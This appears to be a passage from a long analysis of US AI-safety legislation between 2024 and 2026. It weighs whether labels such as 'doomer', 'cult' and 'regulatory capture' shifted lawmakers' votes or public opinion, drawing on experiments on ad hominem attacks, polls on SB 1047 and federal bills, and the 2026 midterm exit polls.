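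This danger applies to Republican officials as well. In June the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models offline. The company says it got about 90 minutes' warning and no specifics. Sacks defended the administration, saying the next move was up to Anthropic. As czar he had also said he wanted to stop Democratic states from putting "woke ideology" into AI models, which is a concern about the content of models' output. Congress can reduce the danger by listing the only grounds on which an agency may block a model and letting a court review each decision. The Senate negotiators had already included court review.

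Lori Trahan's summary of 19 November addressed a different concern, that federal law would weaken state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act banned new state duties but exempted general laws, rules for companies that merely use AI, and the states' own purchasing. Trahan now proposed a federal minimum that would also allow stricter state safety rules. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that her new version would expand incident reporting and make companies disclose and audit their use of AI to build new AI with little human involvement.

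Broadband Breakfast asked who would decide whether a state law is "more protective" than the federal floor, which can be hard to judge. Suppose a state requires incident reports within 24 hours and no audits, while the federal law allows 72 hours but requires audits. A court could strike down the whole state law as weaker, or keep the 24-hour deadline and add the federal audits. Trahan would avoid years of lawsuits by adding a requirement to the bill that courts compare the laws one duty at a time.

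In his second essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) supported a federal floor and set out five principles for the law: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. In June 2025 he had been willing to let a federal standard replace state laws. Now, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he wanted states to be free to go further in most areas, and said that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. Both positions would cost Anthropic money, which fits poorly with the theory that it wants a single, convenient set of federal rules.

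Amodei's case against a pause is still incomplete. He rejects one because authoritarian states might get ahead, because AI will bring great benefits, and because he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz asked whether Amodei would want a pause if every country joined, and complained that he never explained how he knows AI can be built safely or how he would find out that he was wrong. Mowshowitz also noted that Anthropic had written one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept a separate policy, which suggests that companies can meet a duty to publish with a document other than the one they work from.

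No bill had passed by early December. Trump can veto any bill the new Congress passes, and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers. Based on the November figures, an override would need the votes of about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Even without a veto, a bill would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. Possible Republican supporters include Moran, who joined two Democrats in November to launch a House AI safety caucus with more than two dozen members. Ed Mills, an analyst at Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could also attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass. Cruz tried this with the moratorium in 2025, but the Senate removed it.

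## Whether the labels changed votes or opinion

If the labels worked, lawmakers might have repeated them in letters and speeches, votes might have shifted after a burst of them, and people who read an attack on a speaker in an experiment might believe the speaker less than people who didn't read it. There is some evidence of each kind, but very little of it concerns the labels themselves.

Votes are the hardest to interpret. The California Senate's margin for SB 1047 shrank from 32–1 in May 2024 to 30–9 in August, after a summer of attacks on the bill's sponsors. Seven of the 40 senators didn't vote in May, and only one didn't in August. In net terms, two of the eight new opponents had supported the bill in May and six hadn't voted. Some of them may have heard that an extreme ideology was behind the bill, but by then Google, Meta, OpenAI and members of Congress had also come out against it.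 Wiener had meanwhile softened the text, which should have made it easier to support, so the two roll calls can't show how much each of these influences mattered.

It's also hard to tell from comparing bills whether the labels changed votes. SB 53 drew milder language than SB 1047 and became law, but it also required much less of companies. In late spring 2025 David Sacks was talking about a "doomer cult" while working at the White House, and a few weeks later the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium he wanted.

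The campaign against Alex Bores provides a little evidence about voters. Leading the Future's affiliate ran advertisements attacking his past at Palantir, not the RAISE Act. Campaign professionals usually test messages before paying for advertisements, so if they had found that Manhattan Democrats disliked AI safety advocates, they would probably have said more about AI safety.

### Letters, analyses and speeches

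The clearest echo of the labels in Congress is a letter that Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener in August 2024. She wrote that SB 1047 "seems heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks". "Existential" was inaccurate, because the harms the bill defined were far short of extinction. Wiener and two of the bill's sponsors, Teri Olle of Economic Security California and Sneha Revanur of Encode Justice, told Lovely that they were mostly concerned about catastrophes of that smaller size.

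"Hypothetical" is fairer than "science fiction" and closer to an argument. Lofgren also wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy", which is a reason to wait for better tests. Lovely points out that Lofgren had taken hundreds of thousands of dollars from large technology companies and venture capitalists, and that her daughter works on Google's legal team. These ties are a reason to check Lofgren's claims, but they don't show where she got the phrase.

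She could have got it from many places. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how the public debates extreme risks, quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature that called existential-risk stories "fearmongering narratives", and critics in the Washington Post who thought such claims sounded "closer to a religion than research". Neither Nature nor those critics were defending an AI company's profits. Many of the people who disliked talk of extinction wanted stricter rules on the harms AI was already doing, so an official who used similar words may not have got them from an investor's podcast.

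The influence of specific objections to the bill's text is easier to trace than that of the labels. For example, lawmakers removed the exemption that the California Chamber of Commerce had criticised. Gavin Newsom's veto message contained no label, and the only thing Nancy Pelosi repeated from the industry's side was a compliment to Fei-Fei Li.

The labels entered official speech in Washington. But Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who used them as White House advisers, had both been venture capitalists and brought the vocabulary with them, so nobody had to persuade them to adopt it. Donald Trump's executive order of December 2025, which had more legal effect than anything they said, contained none of the labels.

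Nobody seems to have asked legislators whether the labels influenced them. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), a survey of city and county officials, notes that researchers have studied political elites much less than the public or AI experts. A survey of legislative staff might find that the label "doomer" influenced which groups got meetings, an effect that would not appear in the public record.

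### Experiments on attacks

The best experimental evidence on personal attacks comes from outside AI. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (2018), Barnes, Johnston and colleagues gave 439 American college students a list of scientific claims, each attributed to a named researcher. The claims were invented or obscure so that few students would already have a view. Some claims appeared alone, and others came with a sentence attacking the research or the researcher. The students rated each claim on a six-point scale from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose". Barnes and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 199 adults from an online panel.

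The table shows how far each attack lowered people's opinion of the claim, in points on that scale.

| What readers learned about the researcher or the study | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| He had fabricated data in this research | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| He had fabricated data in an earlier paper | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The product's maker had paid him as a consultant for years | 0.59 | 0.83 |
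| His doctorate came from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Others in his field thought him sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The attacks on competence, in the last two rows, had no statistically significant effect. The other four did, and their effects did not differ significantly from one another. So news of a financial interest did about as much damage as a flaw in the study itself, although the researchers had expected it to do less. The effect of the consulting fee, divided by the spread of people's answers, was 0.41 for students and 0.58 for adults, which psychologists usually call moderate.

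This pattern suggests that the charge of regulatory capture is more powerful than "doomer" or "naïveté". Barnes and colleagues explain it with a theory that people trust a speaker for ability, goodwill and integrity, and that attacks on ability matter less. Calling someone a doomer mostly means they have misjudged the future, while the capture charge means they want something from the listener. "Cult" is harder to place because it implies both bad judgement and some dishonesty, and nobody tested it here.

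In the experiment, readers changed their views about as much when they heard what was wrong with the evidence as when they heard about the money. An accusation of fraud that also discredited the data had no more effect than a plain account of a flaw. So an investor with a sound criticism of a compute threshold may gain nothing by adding an insult.

The legislator in the first section should have returned to her original estimate, and gone no lower, when she learned that the chief executive would have made his claim whether or not it was true. Before any attack, students rated one of the claims 3.03 on average, slightly on the favourable side of the 3.5 midpoint. The average effect of a conflict-of-interest attack would move that rating to about 3.6, which is close to neutral. For that claim at least, students would have withdrawn the credit they had given the scientist and gone hardly any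 further.

The experiment differs from a political fight in ways that could weaken or strengthen the effect. The participants had no reason to doubt that the consulting fee was real, and nobody replied on the scientist's behalf, whereas Anthropic could deny that it wanted to capture a regulator. People who have followed an argument for three years also hold their opinions more firmly than participants who had just read one sentence about foot powder.

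A speaker can also make abuse look more respectable. *Toward an experimental account of argumentation*, a 2014 review, describes two experiments in which people read short dialogues and rated, on a seven-point scale, how reasonable the second speaker's reply was. They judged personal abuse less unreasonable when it was presented as a challenge to the first speaker's authority than when it was open. Yann LeCun's remark about the "inexperience" of lab employees took this form, but Marc Andreessen's "cult" did not. However, the experiments measured how fair a reply seemed, and listeners can remember a remark they think is unfair.

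### Experiments on warnings

Researchers have mostly tested the effects of warnings about AI, not of attacks on the people who give them. The largest of these studies examined the accusation, often made alongside the labels, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, run between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

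Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which stayed higher than concern about catastrophe throughout. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result on the edge of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The effect disappeared in the third and largest experiment.

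The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts this as evidence that individual readers are not distracted from present harms. It adds that governments and funders may still have neglected those harms because, unlike individual readers, they have to divide up budgets and agendas. Although the result helped safety advocates, Emma Hoes used their critics' vocabulary when she announced it on social media, contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, objected to the phrase but accepted the finding.

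The distraction argument is also hard to reconcile with Jensen Huang's. Some critics say that talk of existential risk distracts people by increasing hype and investment in AI, while Huang says it scares investors away. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) doubts the critics' claim and offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the money and the fear came afterwards.

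Warnings about extinction can fail to persuade people even when opponents don't attack them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand AI regulation, so the weak result for extinction warnings was unwelcome to their own side.

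The closest thing to a test of the "fear-mongering" label is a set of focus groups from summer 2026. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in which conservative and liberal men and women used a dial to record their reactions to a script. In July the script told them to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the researchers replaced the three executives with an account of the attack on Hugging Face, and participants stopped treating the future dangers as implausible fear-mongering.

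This is weak evidence of a cause, because the August script differed in other ways too. For instance, it included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction and Hollywood. The firm also doesn't say how many people took part or who paid. Conservatives may have discounted the executives because they had heard Sacks and others accuse them of self-interest, but they may equally have disliked technology companies for years. The groups supported specific rules, including a "kill switch", whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

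No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of applying "doomer", "cult" or "regulatory capture" to supporters of an AI bill, though one would not be hard to design. All participants would read the same description of a bill and its sponsor's reasons. One group would read nothing more. The second would also read that the sponsor belongs to a doomer cult, the third would read evidence that the sponsor would profit, and the fourth would read a criticism of the bill's text. Suppose 65 per cent of the first group support the bill and the insult lowers that to 60 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that drop, researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group, or 6,000 in all, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

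### Polls on AI safety laws

Polls on SB 1047 in 2024 give some idea of how much labels could have changed opinion, but they can't show what effect the labels had. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, polled Californians three times and found support for the bill rising from 59 per cent in July to 70 per cent in late August. A poll commissioned by the Center for AI Safety, a sponsor of the bill, found that 77 per cent supported requiring companies to test AI models for safety risks. One commissioned by the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28 per cent in favour of it.

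A later national poll for the Future of Life Institute (2025), which had organised the 2023 pause letter, asked about AI development in general. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a national survey of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels, conducted on 10 and 11 June 2026. The margin of error was 4.2 points.

| Poll | What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
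| AI Policy Institute, California, August 2024 | A bill requiring safety tests, with liability for catastrophes after inadequate precautions | 70% support, 13% oppose |
| California Chamber of Commerce, 2024 | A bill creating a new agency, with possible fines of tens of millions for small start-ups, which some say would drive companies away | 28% support, 46% oppose |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI | Nearly three-quarters support |
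| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Government testing of the most capable models for national security | 59% support, 23% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Whether states may regulate AI | 50% until Congress acts, 20% indefinitely, 16% not at all |

The two California polls described the same bill differently, and their results were 42 points apart. The institute's description was roughly accurate but left out the costs. The Chamber's was mostly about costs and was misleading about small start-ups, which fell far below the bill's cost threshold. Neither description contained insults. Most respondents had probably never heard of SB 1047 and were judging only the description they were given, so a false claim about start-ups could hurt the bill more in such a poll than any name for its supporters.

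The 2026 survey included a counterargument in most of its questions, which makes the answers more reliable. Three questions were plain agree-or-disagree statements, and these drew the highest figures, including 86 per cent for a "guaranteed off switch" on the most powerful systems. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, and this one included no details of how the switch would work or what it would cost.

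These surveys allow a rough test of whether Sacks changed Republican opinion. He had described AI safety as a project of "Trump haters" and leftist donors, and if ordinary Republicans had believed him, they should have turned against safety rules. In June 2026, however, 77 per cent of Republicans chose mandatory standards over no regulation, compared with 82 per cent of Democrats, and only 20 per cent of Republicans wanted to bar states from regulating AI. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, began from a similar observation, that AI had not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies. Sacks may have widened the gap between the parties, but it was only five percentage points on mandatory standards.

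### The November 2026 exit poll

In the NBC News exit poll for the 2026 midterm elections, 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Lau and colleagues say the question was about "AI and data centers", which is broader, and suggest that voters gave lawmakers a mandate on AI policy. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes the subject as "AI data centers". CBS and NBC probably reported the same interviews, because they shared a polling company with four other news organisations in 2025, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

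Voters who call an issue a major factor may have several others. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an NBC poll from October in which only 3 per cent named AI data centres as the country's most important issue. It also reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Reason, a libertarian magazine that favours data centres, suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so the issue no longer distinguished one candidate from another.

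Most of this anger had little to do with catastrophic risk. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, reported in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 65 per cent opposed a data centre in their community. When asked why, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent noise and other effects on quality of life, and 10 per cent utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed a general distrust of AI or its makers. People who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party and ideology, but this correlation does not show that their opposition affected how they planned to vote.

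Trump's September post, which labelled opposition to data centres a "SICK conspiracy", did not end majority opposition among Republicans. In the August survey, 52 per cent of Republicans had opposed a local data centre, and CBS reports that most Republican voters still did in November.

### The people who were labelled

Of the personal charges, the one about money had the clearest effect, since it led Dan Hendrycks to give up his stake in Gray Swan. This agrees with what Barnes and colleagues found, because the charge concerned a conflict of interest that critics could prove.

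Wiener still wrote SB 53 the year after the fight over SB 1047, and Doug Fiefia still won his primary after the White House called his bill unfixable. Far more AI lab employees signed the July 2026 petition than the 2024 letter, which LeCun attributed to naivety. LeCun's comment does not explain the increase well, and neither does the attack on Hugging Face, because few people knew its details by then. Faster models and a milder request might explain it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which mentions name-calling such as "doomer", reports that 78 per cent of 111 experts surveyed thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

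The experience of climate scientists suggests what a longer campaign can do. *A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress* found that climate scientists described attacks from politicians and the media as "relentless" and relied on graveyard humour to cope. One Australian politician had called climate change a "semi-religious belief". These accounts come from people who stayed in the field. Lists of signatories and witnesses would not include anyone who was deterred by "doomer" or "cult" from signing a letter, testifying or taking a job at a safety group. Finding those people would take an anonymous survey of researchers and legislative staff.
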